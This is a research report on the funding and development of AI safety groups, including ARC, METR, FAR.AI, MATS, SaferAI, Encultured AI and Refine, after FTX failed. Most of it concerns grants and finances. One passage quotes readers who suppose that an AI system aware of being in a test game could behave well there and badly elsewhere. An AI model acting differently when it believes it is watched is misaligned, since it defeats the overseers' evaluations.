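|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Open Philanthropy | $265,000 | general support |
| 2022 | FTX Foundation | $1,250,000 | not stated, later returned |
| July 2022 | Long-Term Future Fund | $72,000 or $54,543 | a retreat |
| November 2022 | Open Philanthropy | $1,250,000 | general support over two years |
| Late 2022 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $2,179,000 | general support |
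| Published July 2023 | Future of Life Institute | $1,401,000 | evaluation team |
| No date given | Founders Pledge | $1,846,000 | evaluation team |
| No date given | Effective Ventures (US) | $1,500,000 | general support |

The late 2022 grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund was more than twice as large as any other on that round's list. The table may already include some of the fund's later grants for the evaluation team, because the Founders Pledge entry reads "General Support of Arc Evals Team", which is how the fund words its own grants, and Jaan Tallinn could have paid a grant through Founders Pledge.

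ARC's tax filings give the totals. The 2022 figures come from Intellispect and Give Freely, and those for 2023 from Cause IQ.

| Year | Income | Spending | Total assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $4,466,022 | about $1.4 million | $4,716,204 |
| 2023 | $10,043,597 | $6,272,135 | $7,411,763 |

The five grants dated 2022 add up to about $5 million, more than ARC's reported income for that year. ARC must have recorded some of the grant money later, or left out the FTX grant because it planned to return the money. Across both years, ARC's income was about $4.7 million more than all the grants in the first table, so roughly a third of that income came from other donors or from grants missing from the list.

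Much less is known about 2021. Intellispect's figure for the growth in spending implies that ARC spent roughly $460,000 in its first year. It can't have carried more than about $1.6 million into 2022, so its 2021 income was at most about $2.1 million. Open Philanthropy lists no grant to ARC before March 2022, so the first donors remain unidentified.

### Returning the FTX money

After FTX failed, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) announced that it would return the whole $1.25 million. ARC's *Funding from FTX* explains that the money "morally (if not legally)" belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. ARC set the money aside until it could see how to return it responsibly, and said it might change its mind if, for example, the customers got all their money back.

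ARC said the decision was particularly straightforward for itself because it hadn't spent most of the grant and other supporters were happy to fill the gap. It thought the moral question was harder for groups that had poorer prospects of raising more money and had already spent their grants, especially on projects they would not have started without FTX.

An update from 2024 reports that ARC had returned the grant to the bankruptcy estate, less legal and administrative expenses. It doesn't give the date or the final amount, but the tax filings offer a clue. In 2023 ARC's income exceeded its spending by $3,771,462, yet its total assets rose by only $2,695,559. Unless there was some other accounting adjustment, its debts must have fallen by the difference:

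$3,771,462 − $2,695,559 = $1,075,903

This would fit if ARC recorded the FTX grant as a debt at the end of 2022 and repaid it during 2023, minus about $174,000 in costs. ARC could also have paid off a different debt, so the only firm conclusion is that the estate had the money by some point in 2024.

### Whether Open Philanthropy replaced the grant

Open Philanthropy's second grant to ARC was for exactly the amount that FTX had given, and Good Ventures dates it to November 2022, the month FTX failed. It may have been meant to replace FTX's money, though Open Philanthropy describes it as following its support from March and doesn't mention FTX.

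The matching amount is weak evidence, since $1.25 million is a round sum and Open Philanthropy spread it over two years. The timing is ambiguous too. Staff may have nearly finished reviewing the grant before the collapse, but an urgent request from a group they knew could also have moved quickly. They knew ARC, since Karnofsky advised its evaluation team and ARC's 2023 tax filing lists him as an officer. ARC never named the supporters who were happy to fill its funding gap. Open Philanthropy may well have been one of them, but the public record doesn't settle whether it made this grant to fill the gap.

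Applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund round that funded ARC closed ten weeks before FTX went bankrupt, so ARC almost certainly applied before it had a funding gap to fill. Tallinn and his advisers could still have increased the grant after the bankruptcy.

### Why ARC could afford it

After setting aside the FTX grant, ARC had about $3.5 million at the end of 2022. That would have lasted 30 months at its 2022 average spending of roughly $117,000 a month, but less than seven months at its 2023 average of about $523,000. ARC could therefore have returned the grant and continued at its existing size, but it needed new donations to expand its evaluations.

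These figures may overstate ARC's cash, because total assets can include grants promised but not yet paid. They also don't show how much ARC depended on two funders. If the $4.7 million included the full late 2022 grants from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, ARC would have had only about $37,000 without those grants and the FTX money.

ARC's own explanation, that other funders made the return affordable, therefore looks right. Its low spending also helped, since a group can't easily return money it has spent on salaries. Lightcone had already spent or committed almost all of its FTX money, so the difference between the two cases is weak evidence of which group had better principles.

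Christiano's reputation probably helped ARC, which had eight employees, to raise more money than it was spending, so it still had most of the FTX grant when the exchange failed. A less well-known founder with the same views about what FTX's customers were owed might have had to choose between repaying them and paying the staff.

### How the evaluation team became METR

In 2023 the evaluation team announced that it was leaving ARC to become a separate non-profit. It took the name METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). METR briefly explained publicly that its "incubation period" at ARC was ending, which suggests the arrangement was always meant to be temporary.

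ARC's theory and evaluations teams had little reason to stay together. ARC Evals described itself as largely separate from ARC's other work, and donors were giving it grants meant only for evaluations. The theorists were running a prize for a problem about filling in missing matrix entries, while Barnes's team was testing unreleased models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Barnes led METR at first. In 2024 Emma Abele moved from president to executive director, and Barnes became head of research.

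The financial separation was completed after the split was announced. Barnes and several colleagues received about 30% of their 2024 pay from a related organisation, according to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. This was probably ARC, which would have kept them on its payroll for the first few months of the year.

ARC also made a single grant of $4.5 million in 2024, almost certainly to METR, though Grantable's record doesn't name the recipient. METR's net assets at the end of 2024 equalled its surplus for the year, so it had started the year with none. It took in $13.6 million and spent $8.2 million. If the ARC grant did go to METR, it made up a third of METR's income, and about $9.1 million came from elsewhere.

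Much of the new money came through the Audacious Project, a funding programme based at the conference organisation TED. METR calls this its first institutional-scale funding. The four funders that had supported most of the cohort became less important to METR. According to Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)*, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $548,000 for METR in 2025, of which $428,000 was a matching pledge.

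### Money from AI companies

METR takes no payment from the companies whose models it evaluates, and it has tightened its rule on donations from their employees. In an earlier fundraising post, Elizabeth Barnes wrote that METR would accept donations from individual employees if they were not senior decision-makers and such donations made up less than half of its funding. By late 2026, METR's *Why donate?* ruled out any donation made by employees of leading AI companies or at their direction.

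The stricter rule now prevents METR from accepting gifts from many of the people other alignment groups expect to become their next large donors. Barnes wrote that fundraising limited METR's hiring to some degree, and that METR had to compete for researchers with AI companies whose pay was soaring.

It still depends on the companies, which give it substantial free use of their models for general research as well as evaluations. It also had close personal ties to them in its early days. Karnofsky, the team's adviser, is married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic.

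### The two organisations in late 2026

| | ARC | METR |
|---|---|---|
| Named staff | 5 full-time researchers and 1 person in operations | 25 technical and 7 operations staff, besides leaders and policy staff |
| Latest finances, for 2024 | $3.7 million in total assets | $13.6 million in income, $6.5 million in total assets |
| Main work | mathematical methods for explaining neural networks | tests of AI agents and reviews of AI companies' safety claims |
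| Known supporters | mainly the early grants above | the Audacious Project, several foundations, individuals and Britain's AI Security Institute |

ARC has returned to roughly its original size and purpose, so it counts as a survivor. Christiano left to work on AI safety for the US government and is now ARC's executive director again, according to ARC. Its researchers want to predict a neural network's average output by analysing its structure instead of running it on many examples. In 2026 ARC opened a public contest to improve its methods on small random networks.

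Christiano has also joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI. If the two groups had stayed together, the director of the charity reviewing OpenAI's models would have been a member of that board.

METR's role is now much closer to an auditor's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team would have access similar to that of Anthropic's own employees. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto what they publish. Dmytro Sizov (2026) reported for the Ukrainian site InternetUA that Anthropic can require redactions in a few narrow categories, such as customer data and model architecture, and that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

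By contrast, Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, noted that Anthropic itself thought pooled or government funding would be better. Because donors fund METR, it avoids the conflict of interest of being paid by the company it evaluates, but donors can't give it access to Anthropic's records.

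METR published two reports on Anthropic on 5 November, under terms that let the company redact any non-public information. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

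## FAR.AI and MATS: two groups that grew after the shock

Like the Alignment Research Center, FAR.AI and MATS grew in the years after FTX failed. FAR.AI had started by lending engineers to alignment researchers, and MATS by finding mentors for people who wanted to become researchers.

### Engineers for other people's research

FAR.AI introduced itself in July 2022 as the Fund for Alignment Research. Its leaders were Ethan Perez, who had recently finished a doctorate at New York University, and the doctoral students Adam Gleave, Scott Emmons and Claudia Shi. They had noticed that many academics and independent researchers wanted collaborators but had no easy way to hire them. Many talented people also wanted to work on AI safety but couldn't find a first job in it.

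The Fund for Alignment Research recruited and managed its own engineers and writers, then assigned them to researchers' projects. It called this "a technical team as a service" and contrasted it with BERI, which mainly handled administration for university labs and hired people at their request. The group gave priority to its four leaders' own projects but was also trying out work with labs at Cambridge and Berkeley. Researchers paid nothing at first because general support grants covered the cost, but the group planned to charge heavy users at cost later.

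Engineers worked on renewable contracts of 6 to 12 months at $50 to $100 an hour, so a full-time engineer cost roughly $100,000 to $200,000 a year. The Fund for Alignment Research's *Operations Manager* (2022), a job advertisement, explains that the group's fiscal sponsor, the Players Philanthropy Fund, didn't allow it to hire employees directly. One advantage of this restriction was that the group could shrink by letting contracts expire if a grant fell through.

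### The Language Model Safety Fund was an earlier name

The Language Model Safety Fund, which won $582,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in early 2022, was almost certainly the same project as the Fund for Alignment Research. The best evidence is a $425,800 grant that Good Ventures lists under the first name and Open Philanthropy lists under the second. In almost identical descriptions, both organizations say that Perez leads the project and plans to hire four engineers to study misalignment in language models.

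Open Philanthropy later gave the Fund for Alignment Research $463,693 for Perez's projects and described the grant as following its support from October 2021. That support came nine months before the group introduced itself under that name. The Players Philanthropy Fund also received money under both names. A merger could explain some of this, but nothing suggests that the Language Model Safety Fund ever had separate leaders or staff.

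The Survival and Flourishing Fund therefore supported eight cohort groups between late 2021 and late 2022, not nine, and seven of the eight received more money later. FAR.AI's two grants from the fund in 2022 total $1,106,000. FAR.AI dates its founding to July 2022, although its work began in 2021.

### FAR.AI's money after FTX failed

FAR.AI lost FTX's support for one project, the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks that larger language models do worse on. The FTX Future Fund had listed $250,000 for it. In December 2022, Open Philanthropy gave FAR.AI $49,500 for the contest. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), the paper on the results, acknowledges Open Philanthropy's funding of the prize. The grant was about a fifth of the original sum, but a contest pays only for winning entries, so the organisers may not have needed the rest.

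Open Philanthropy's *FAR AI — General Support (2022)* records another $625,000 from the same month, and Longterm Wiki lists $50,000 for research on how models work internally. The three grants total $724,500, about 90% of what Open Philanthropy gave the cohort that December. They came during the pause, but FAR.AI was an existing grantee.

The group had also become an independent charity in October, according to *We are committed to transparency*, a page of its accounts and policies. It could now receive grants directly and hire employees. *FAR AI INC* lists total assets of $1,493,634 at the end of 2022, enough for a little over six months at the group's average spending for 2023. The group could therefore keep working but needed new grants to expand.

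### From lending engineers to running an institute

In March 2023, FAR.AI opened FAR.Labs, a shared office in Berkeley for people working on AI safety, with $280,000 from Open Philanthropy. By December the office had about 40 members, mostly from four organisations, and MATS was one of its tenants. FAR.AI had 12 full-time staff by then, five of them technical, according to *What’s New at FAR.AI* (2023).

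FAR.AI also ran events, including a two-day workshop in New Orleans for about 140 machine learning researchers, just before a major conference in the field. Open Philanthropy gave $166,500 for the workshop, or about $1,200 per participant. FAR.AI also helped organise the first International Dialogue on AI Safety, where senior scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, agreed on a joint statement on technical and policy measures.

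FAR.AI now chose more of its own research topics. *2023 Alignment Research Updates* (2023) describes three: finding weaknesses in AI systems, including programs that play the board game Go better than any human; teaching models what people want with less data; and testing models for safety problems. FAR.AI tried several topics at once and put more effort into those that did well, so one failed idea would not leave the whole group without a purpose.

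The original service continued on a smaller scale. In 2023 the charity behind Manifund gave FAR.AI $400,100 for computing and other costs of Perez's research, more than 25 times Manifund's average regrant. In early 2024 Open Philanthropy gave FAR.AI $645,750 for independent researchers whom Perez would mentor.

The table shows FAR.AI's growth. The 2022 income figure covers only the months after FAR.AI became a charity, and the 2023 figure comes from Kindora's *FAR AI INC*. For later years, the figures are totals of the grants listed in Grantable's *Far Ai Inc*, which may be incomplete.

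| Year | Income | Staff | Main funders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $1.5 million | mostly contractors | Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn |
| 2023 | $8.1 million | 12, of whom 5 were technical | Open Philanthropy, Tallinn and donors giving through other charities |
| 2024 | at least $8.2 million | unclear | Open Philanthropy and donors giving through other charities |
| 2025 | at least $15.4 million | about 15 researchers | Coefficient Giving, the renamed Open Philanthropy |
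| 2026 | no full-year figure yet | more than 30 researchers planned | Coefficient Giving, through a three-year grant |

In December 2023, FAR.AI wanted to hire up to five more technical staff but said its secured funding would comfortably cover only one or two. Its tax filing seems to tell a different story. It spent $2.8 million that year and had $7.7 million in total assets at the end of it, which gives

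$7.7 million ÷ ($2.8 million ÷ 12) = 33 months

of runway. But as with the Alignment Research Center, the total may include unpaid grants, and some of the money was for specific projects such as Perez's. A large gift could also have arrived in the last days of December. FAR.AI was probably short of money it could freely spend on salaries, even though it looked rich on paper.

New grants soon made hiring easier. Good Ventures' *FAR.AI — General Support (2024)* lists a three-year grant of $2.16 million, awarded in April 2024. Open Philanthropy's *FAR AI — AI Field Building* lists another $1.8 million, awarded the same month, for bringing people into the field.

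The largest increase came in 2025, when FAR.AI secured more than $30 million, most of it from one funder. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building* describes a grant of $28,675,000 over three years from Coefficient Giving, which had already given $6.7 million that April. The Survival and Flourishing Fund offered $200,000 plus up to $719,000 in matching money. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) nevertheless names five principal supporters and says that diversified funding will help FAR.AI survive changes in what funders want.

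The three-year grant still gives FAR.AI unusual security. It provides about $9.6 million a year, more than the group's total income in 2023. FAR.AI planned to spend its new funding on more researchers, a policy team, and fellowships for at least 20 people a year.

FAR.AI now describes itself as "an AI security research and adoption non-profit", which puts more weight on getting companies and governments to use its research. It tests models before their release and advises the companies that make them. Unlike METR, it charges AI companies for its work, but it limits income from for-profit developers to 10% of its total revenue. It also accepts confidentiality agreements that can stop it from discussing unreleased models, though not models that are already public.

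The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI companies, backs the AI Safety Fund, one of FAR.AI's five principal supporters. The forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists a FAR.AI project comparing the safety of language models with the abilities of people trying to misuse them. FAR.AI's 10% limit also covers charities that act on behalf of AI companies, so a large increase in this kind of support could raise the question of whether the limit applies.

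FAR.AI counts as a survivor because it still does and supports AI safety research. Its way of working has changed more than its purpose.

### MATS: mentors and a few months of paid research

MATS originally stood for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars. It pairs each newcomer, called a scholar, with an experienced mentor for a funded period of research. In one programme, scholars wrote a research plan, which former scholars graded, and presented their results at the end. Some scholars continue their projects afterwards in an extension of about four months.

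The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, a university programme on threats to humanity's future, ran the first round of MATS in the winter of 2021–22. MATS did not need its own legal entity then, so other people and organisations received its grants. The Long-Term Future Fund recorded $300,000 for Viktor Warlop and Oliver Zhang to run the second programme. This may be the same grant as the $316,000 the fund gave in June 2022.

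In October 2022, Open Philanthropy gave $457,000 for MATS through Conjecture, an alignment company that was also running its own programme, Refine. Conjecture was in London, so some of the money may have helped scholars work there. Because MATS received money through host organisations, its yearly income is much harder to trace than FAR.AI's, which appears in FAR.AI's own tax filings.

The table shows the two grants alongside figures for scholars. The figures for the first five programmes and for summer 2025 come from Longterm Wiki, and the estimate for the first four is based on the reply rate of an alumni survey.

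| Date | Money or people |
|---|---|
| June 2022 | $316,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund |
| October 2022 | $457,000 from Open Philanthropy, through Conjecture |
| By summer 2023 | about 157 scholars in four programmes |
| By early 2024 | 213 scholars and 47 mentors in five programmes |
| April to July 2024 | 36 scholars in the extension |
| Summer 2025 | 98 scholars and 57 mentors in one programme |

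The summer 2025 programme was more than twice as large as the first five, which averaged about 43 scholars each. The extension also grew, from 26 scholars to 36 in 2024. They worked in London, in Berkeley or remotely. Two full-time staff helped the London scholars manage their research, and the scholars visited Google DeepMind's offices, according to *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective*.

The October 2022 grant was well timed, because FTX failed the next month and Open Philanthropy paused most new grants just as MATS was due to run its third programme. The Long-Term Future Fund's shortage of money in 2023 was probably harder on former scholars than on MATS itself, because people leaving the summer programme often needed a small grant to continue their research. By the end of one programme, scholars considered funding a bigger obstacle to a career in alignment than they had at the start.

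### What the surveys and papers measure

MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes in 2024, and 72 of them, or 46%, replied. Of these, 78% said they were working on alignment, 49% in a job or internship and 29% independently. Only one person reported working on making AI more capable. Just over half had applied for a job since MATS and got past the first interview. Of those who gave more details, 64% had accepted an offer.

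The low reply rate leaves a wide range of possible results. If 72 replies were 46% of the total, there were about 157 alumni, and about 56 of those who replied were working on alignment. The share among all alumni could be as low as

56 ÷ 157 = 36%

if none of the other 85 were doing so, or as high as

(56 + 85) ÷ 157 = 90%

if all of them were. Both extremes are unlikely. But people who had left the field had less reason to reply, so 78% is probably too high.

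Many of the independent researchers would have needed grants, sometimes from the same funders that supported MATS. MATS's apparent success would therefore depend partly on how plentiful small grants were that year, even if the quality of its teaching stayed the same.

The figures for the extension are closer to a measure of research output. About five months after it ended, MATS found that 75% of the scholars had published their results in some form, and that 57% of those, or about 43% of all the scholars, had work accepted at a conference. The other forms of publication were less demanding, since a forum post or a collection of code could count.

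A later survey, in the third quarter of 2025, received 123 replies, mostly from alumni of recent programmes. *Where do MATS alumni go?* warns that participation was voluntary and that engaged and successful alumni were overrepresented. The survey also asked alumni how MATS had helped them, but people can't easily tell how their careers would have gone without it.

FAR.AI's main evidence is its published work. By December 2023 it had produced 13 papers, some of which appeared at leading conferences such as ICML and EMNLP. Because reviewers at these conferences are independent of FAR.AI and its funders, an accepted paper is better evidence of quality than a favourable survey answer. But reviewers judge whether a paper is sound and interesting, and a good paper may still do little to make AI safer.

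### What would have happened anyway

A funder choosing between groups needs to know each group's counterfactual impact, meaning the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Neither the surveys nor the list of papers measures this.

Suppose MATS accepts 100 people and 78 of them later work on alignment. If 60 of 100 equally strong people who never attended would also have entered the field, MATS added 18 researchers, not 78. MATS chooses people who already have ability and interest, so many of them would probably have entered the field anyway.

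A better study would compare scholars MATS barely accepted with applicants it barely rejected. The two groups should be similar, so a difference in their later work would be stronger evidence of MATS's effect. Researchers would have to follow up the rejected applicants as carefully as the scholars, and many of those rejected might later have attended MATS or a similar programme.

Even this comparison would miss some effects. If a former scholar takes a job that another good candidate would have filled, the field gains only the difference between the two. MATS could also increase the number of jobs, because its alumni sometimes start organisations, such as Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. A survey that counts each person's job separately would miss the people such an organisation hires.

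FAR.AI's papers raise a similar problem. Its founders were already active researchers at strong universities, and some of the work would probably have appeared without FAR.AI. At its launch, the group said its research had already produced a method for training models from written feedback, so its publication record includes projects from before it had much of an organisation. Its early service may have been easier to judge than its later research, because a funder could ask each researcher whether their project would have gone ahead without FAR.AI's engineers.

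### How the two compare as grant recipients

FAR.AI had more independent support when FTX failed. Its known grants from October 2021 to December 2022, apart from the FTX prize money, include about $1.6 million from Open Philanthropy and $1.1 million from Tallinn. MATS's two known grants from 2022 relied much more on Open Philanthropy. Counting its 40% share of the Long-Term Future Fund's money, it supplied about

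$457,000 + 0.4 × $316,000 = $583,000

or three-quarters of the total, though MATS may have had other donors.

FAR.AI had fewer independent funders than the number of names in its tax records. Grantable lists 14 funders, but about 87% of the money came from three charities that pass on other people's donations: National Philanthropic Trust, Silicon Valley Community Foundation and Founders Pledge. In 2022, Silicon Valley Community Foundation gave $625,000, the same amount as Open Philanthropy's general support grant, and Founders Pledge gave $524,000, the amount the Survival and Flourishing Fund had recommended. The second match also makes it more likely that the Founders Pledge money for the Alignment Research Center's evaluation team came from Tallinn.

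MATS could change size more easily because it chose a new group of scholars for each programme and could accept fewer if it raised less money. If the $316,000 grant had covered 39 scholars, the average for the first four programmes, each place would have cost about $8,000. A cut of $100,000 would then have meant about 12 fewer scholars, while the rest of the programme went ahead. Staff numbers were harder to cut because MATS had to recruit mentors and select scholars months in advance.

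FAR.AI started with some of the same flexibility because its contracts were short. It lost part of that flexibility when it hired permanent staff and opened an office, both of which needed money every month, but these changes let it keep experienced people and take on longer projects. It could also grow in several directions, since a funder could pay for the office, a workshop or one research project without supporting everything else. That suited Open Philanthropy's practice of ranking parts of a request separately. But many small project grants could still leave FAR.AI short of money for salaries, as seems to have happened in December 2023.

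Funders could check some of each group's results within a year. For each cohort, MATS could report how many scholars had finished, what they had published and whether their mentors thought well of them. FAR.AI could point to papers, workshop attendance and a full office. A theory group such as the Alignment Research Center might work on one hard problem for years with little to show until it succeeded, so its funders had to rely much more on trust in its researchers.

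## SaferAI, Encultured AI and Refine: changed aims and an early ending

SaferAI, Encultured AI and Refine all began in 2021 or 2022, and within about three years each had changed its work or stopped. Money seems to have played little part in any of the three cases, despite the loss of grant money after FTX failed.

A lack of money did contribute to the end of AI Safety Support, which ran out of funds while waiting for a grant decision. A shortage can also hasten a change that people already wanted. This is harder to detect because the reasons they give for the change may be true but incomplete.

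### SaferAI: standards, ratings and risk models

Siméon Campos founded SaferAI, a French non-profit, after co-founding EffiSciences, which trained hundreds of French students in AI safety. Jaan Tallinn gave SaferAI $214,000 in late 2022 for general support, so the grant is little evidence of what SaferAI planned to do. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists SaferAI itself as the receiving charity, which suggests that it didn't need a fiscal sponsor.

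The best evidence of SaferAI's early aims is an undated biography, the Foresight Institute's *Simeon Campos*, which describes SaferAI as building infrastructure for auditing general-purpose AI and managing its risks. An audit is an independent check of an AI system or the company that makes it. The biography was probably written before SaferAI published its ratings of AI companies, since it doesn't mention them. Campos was already helping to write technical standards when it was written, with a particular interest in language models.

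By April 2025, SaferAI was researching risk management, rating how well leading AI companies managed risk, and taking part in standards bodies, according to SCAI's *Siméon CAMPOS* (2025), a biography for a conference on AI in Singapore.

The research includes risk models, which break a possible harm into steps and estimate each one. A simple model of cybercrime might be

expected yearly damage = attempts × chance of success × damage per success

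Suppose criminals attempt a certain attack 50 times a year, succeed 4% of the time and do $2 million of damage whenever they succeed. The expected damage is $4 million a year. If an AI system raises their chance of success to 6%, the expected damage rises to $6 million, so the system adds $2 million a year. A company could set a limit on the added damage before releasing a model. The 6% is hard to estimate, because nobody can observe how criminals will use a model that isn't public yet.

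SaferAI would have had little to compare in its ratings in 2022, because the leading AI companies only began publishing detailed policies for managing catastrophic risks in 2023.

The standards work takes place at ISO/IEC, which sets international standards, and CEN-CENELEC, which sets European ones. The European Union's AI Act made this work much more important. The European Commission proposed the law in April 2021, it came into force in August 2024, and its rules for general-purpose models began to apply a year later. Makers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks, but the law leaves much of the method open. A company that follows an approved European standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers, so the people who write the standards have a large say in what companies do.

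Regulation thus created a demand that grants alone could not, because a grant can pay someone to design a good way of managing AI risk but can't oblige a company to use it. SaferAI also hired for this new audience. Its head of policy, Chloé Touzet, is a former OECD researcher who works to get French, European and international policymakers to promote good risk management, according to her OECD profile.

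Demand for the work did not necessarily bring in money, though. Standards bodies don't normally pay the experts on their committees, so SaferAI probably still depended on donors. Its first grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the $406,000 listed since then total $620,000. Over four years that is

$620,000 ÷ 4 = $155,000 a year

If an employee costs twice their salary, this would pay for one person earning about $78,000. SaferAI had at least a director and a head of policy, so it must have had other income, but the source is unclear.

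The funding shift probably didn't cause the change in SaferAI's work. The FTX Future Fund's public list, though incomplete, shows no grant to SaferAI, and the group received money from Tallinn in the same round in which other groups hoped to replace lost funding. Unpaid committee work would also have been an odd choice for a group short of cash. The new law and the sudden public interest in language models after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 are better explanations. SaferAI doesn't seem to have explained the change publicly, so this is an inference from the timing.

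How much SaferAI changed is also debatable. It counts as a survivor if its original purpose was auditing and risk management, which it still pursues, but as a pivot to policy if it began as a technical research group. The first reading fits the early biography better. Another OECD profile, *Siméon Campos*, calls its founder a board member rather than chief executive, so he may have handed over daily management.

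### Encultured AI: from a video game to health care

Andrew Critch, who helped design the S-Process, and Nick Hay founded Encultured AI in 2021 to build an online video game in which people would play alongside experimental AI systems. If a system spoiled the players' fun, the company would take that as a sign that the system shouldn't be allowed to act on its own in the real world.

Unlike most of the cohort, Encultured was a for-profit company, though it had a public benefit mission. VCBacked's *Encultured AI* (2023) lists $4.1 million in total funding, with the latest round in March 2023. VCBacked is a commercial database that doesn't name the investors, so the figures are only a rough guide. If they are right, Encultured was raising money four months after FTX failed, when many alignment charities were still waiting to hear from funders.

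The company's known links to grant funders don't explain where this money came from. Hay was a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund in late 2022, but neither of the fund's lists for that year includes a grant to Encultured. Protocol Labs' *Encultured AI* places the company in a network of technology teams but doesn't mention an investment. Encultured is a borderline member of the cohort because its early backers' aims are unknown.

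At $75,000 a month, the spending of the hypothetical group in the first section, $4.1 million would last

$4,100,000 ÷ $75,000 = 55 months

or more than four and a half years. Encultured's actual spending isn't public, and it had presumably used some of the money before the last round. Even so, it had far more time to experiment than a charity with six months of runway.

Investors also allow a company to change its aims, which grants often don't. They own part of the company, so they can profit from whatever it sells next. If a game looks unlikely to make money, they have good reason to accept a different product, and they may insist on one. A charity that turned from testing AI to helping patients would have to persuade alignment funders to renew its grants, even if it had general support. There is no public evidence that Encultured's investors asked for the change, or even that they were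 consulted.

Encultured turned to health between August 2022, when it announced the game, and autumn 2024. About two years after the announcement, a reader pointed out that the company's blog now described a move into health care and asked Critch what had happened to the game, wanting to know whether another team should take over the idea.

*My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (Critch, 2024) explains why Critch chose health but not why the company dropped the game. He estimated a chance of about 35% that people would lose control of one of the first very powerful AI systems and die out as a result. He saw a further 50% chance that humanity would survive that stage but then gradually hand the economy over to machines until it no longer supported human life. He thought too few people were working on the second danger.

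His remedy was to strengthen industries that exist to serve people, especially health care but also farming and education. Companies in these industries have a commercial interest in keeping people alive and well, so they might resist an economy that runs entirely for machines. He described his work as moving from game theory to video games with caring relationships, and then to health care.

One reader asked how people could protect such industries for long if machines held all the economic, political and military power. Critch agreed that they couldn't, and said people therefore had to keep some of that power. Another reader thought machine-run industries would grow so fast that anything serving only humans would soon be tiny by comparison. A third doubted that the essay made a full case for the work.

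Critch said that good businesses could often pay for themselves and so give people more ways to fund useful work. That may have been part of the appeal of a company that sells a service. He didn't mention a shortage of money, and his comment doesn't show that Encultured had run out of money for the game.

It is unclear when the founders became interested in health. In a 2022 post about its plans, Encultured AI described its mission as developing technologies that help humanity survive and flourish, which is broad enough to include health care. The company later wrote on its blog that health care was a likely next step after gaming, but the founders could have reached that view before or after FTX failed.

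The difficulty of making a game is a more plausible reason for the change than a shortage of grants. When Encultured AI announced its plan, one reader put the chance that the team would give up within a year at about 80%. The reader, who had tried and failed to make games, saw no sign that the company had worked out what players would do, and advised it to build AI for existing game studios instead. Part of this criticism was mistaken, because the reader had overlooked a game developer on the team's web page. But someone who had spent years designing partly cooperative games also thought the founders were underestimating the work.

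Others doubted that the tests would be useful. An AI system that realised it was in a game might behave well there and badly elsewhere. Hiding the fact that it was in a game would be especially hard if members of the public were playing. One reader suggested limiting the game to a few experts, but that would produce much less data.

None of these readers had inside knowledge, and a prediction that a project will fail doesn't show why it ended. Their doubts do show that Encultured already had serious problems to solve before FTX collapsed. More money wouldn't have removed the doubt about whether behaviour in a game predicts behaviour outside it.

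The new business helps patients directly by collecting their medical records, researching their questions with AI tools and preparing them for appointments with doctors. Encultured's *Client waitlist form for patients & clinicians interested in AI-assisted healthcare* lists seven names that the company was trying out in advertisements, including HealthcareAgents and BayesMed, so it was still working out how to attract customers. It served mostly people in the United States.

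Encultured counts as a group that pivoted because its main product no longer tests AI systems. Critch would see more continuity, since he regards the health business as a way to reduce the danger from AI. But he wrote that he spent only one to one and a half days a week on controlling AI, mostly through his university research and his work for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. According to Longterm Wiki's *Andrew Critch*, he still listed himself as chief executive in the spring of 2026, with a third project, theMultiplicity.ai, alongside Encultured and HealthcareAgents.

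The grant shortage probably didn't cause this change, if VCBacked's date for the last round is right. It is harder to tell whether the founders lost faith in the game, found health more promising or couldn't raise another round for a game company.

### Refine: one cohort of five

Refine was a three-month programme for people who might develop new approaches to alignment. Adam Shimi ran it inside Conjecture, the London alignment company, with money from the Long-Term Future Fund. The size of the grant is unclear. Conjecture is outside the cohort, but Refine is included because it had its own philanthropic funding.

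Shimi set out the idea for Refine in July 2022, in Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment*. Conceptual alignment researchers try to work out what could go wrong with powerful AI and what a solution would look like, mainly by reasoning rather than experiments. Shimi thought the field had far too few approaches. It was hard to enter, and newcomers who found a mentor usually ended up working on the mentor's ideas. Refine would teach newcomers a little and then give them repeated feedback on their own ideas.

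The first cohort of five participants ran from August to October 2022. Shimi reported the results in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022). He had aimed to produce researchers with radically different research programmes of their own, and by that standard he scored Refine zero out of five. Two participants were pursuing their own ideas, but these weren't very different from existing work. One was still developing an idea, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one wanted more training before starting on alignment.

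The programme had some successes. Participants published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, a site for research in the field, and several established researchers thought the participants had gained a deep understanding of the problem. All five participants said they would highly recommend Refine and that it had been more useful than what they would have done otherwise. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because some of them already worked in alignment, and they may have been reluctant to disappoint the organiser after spending three months with him.

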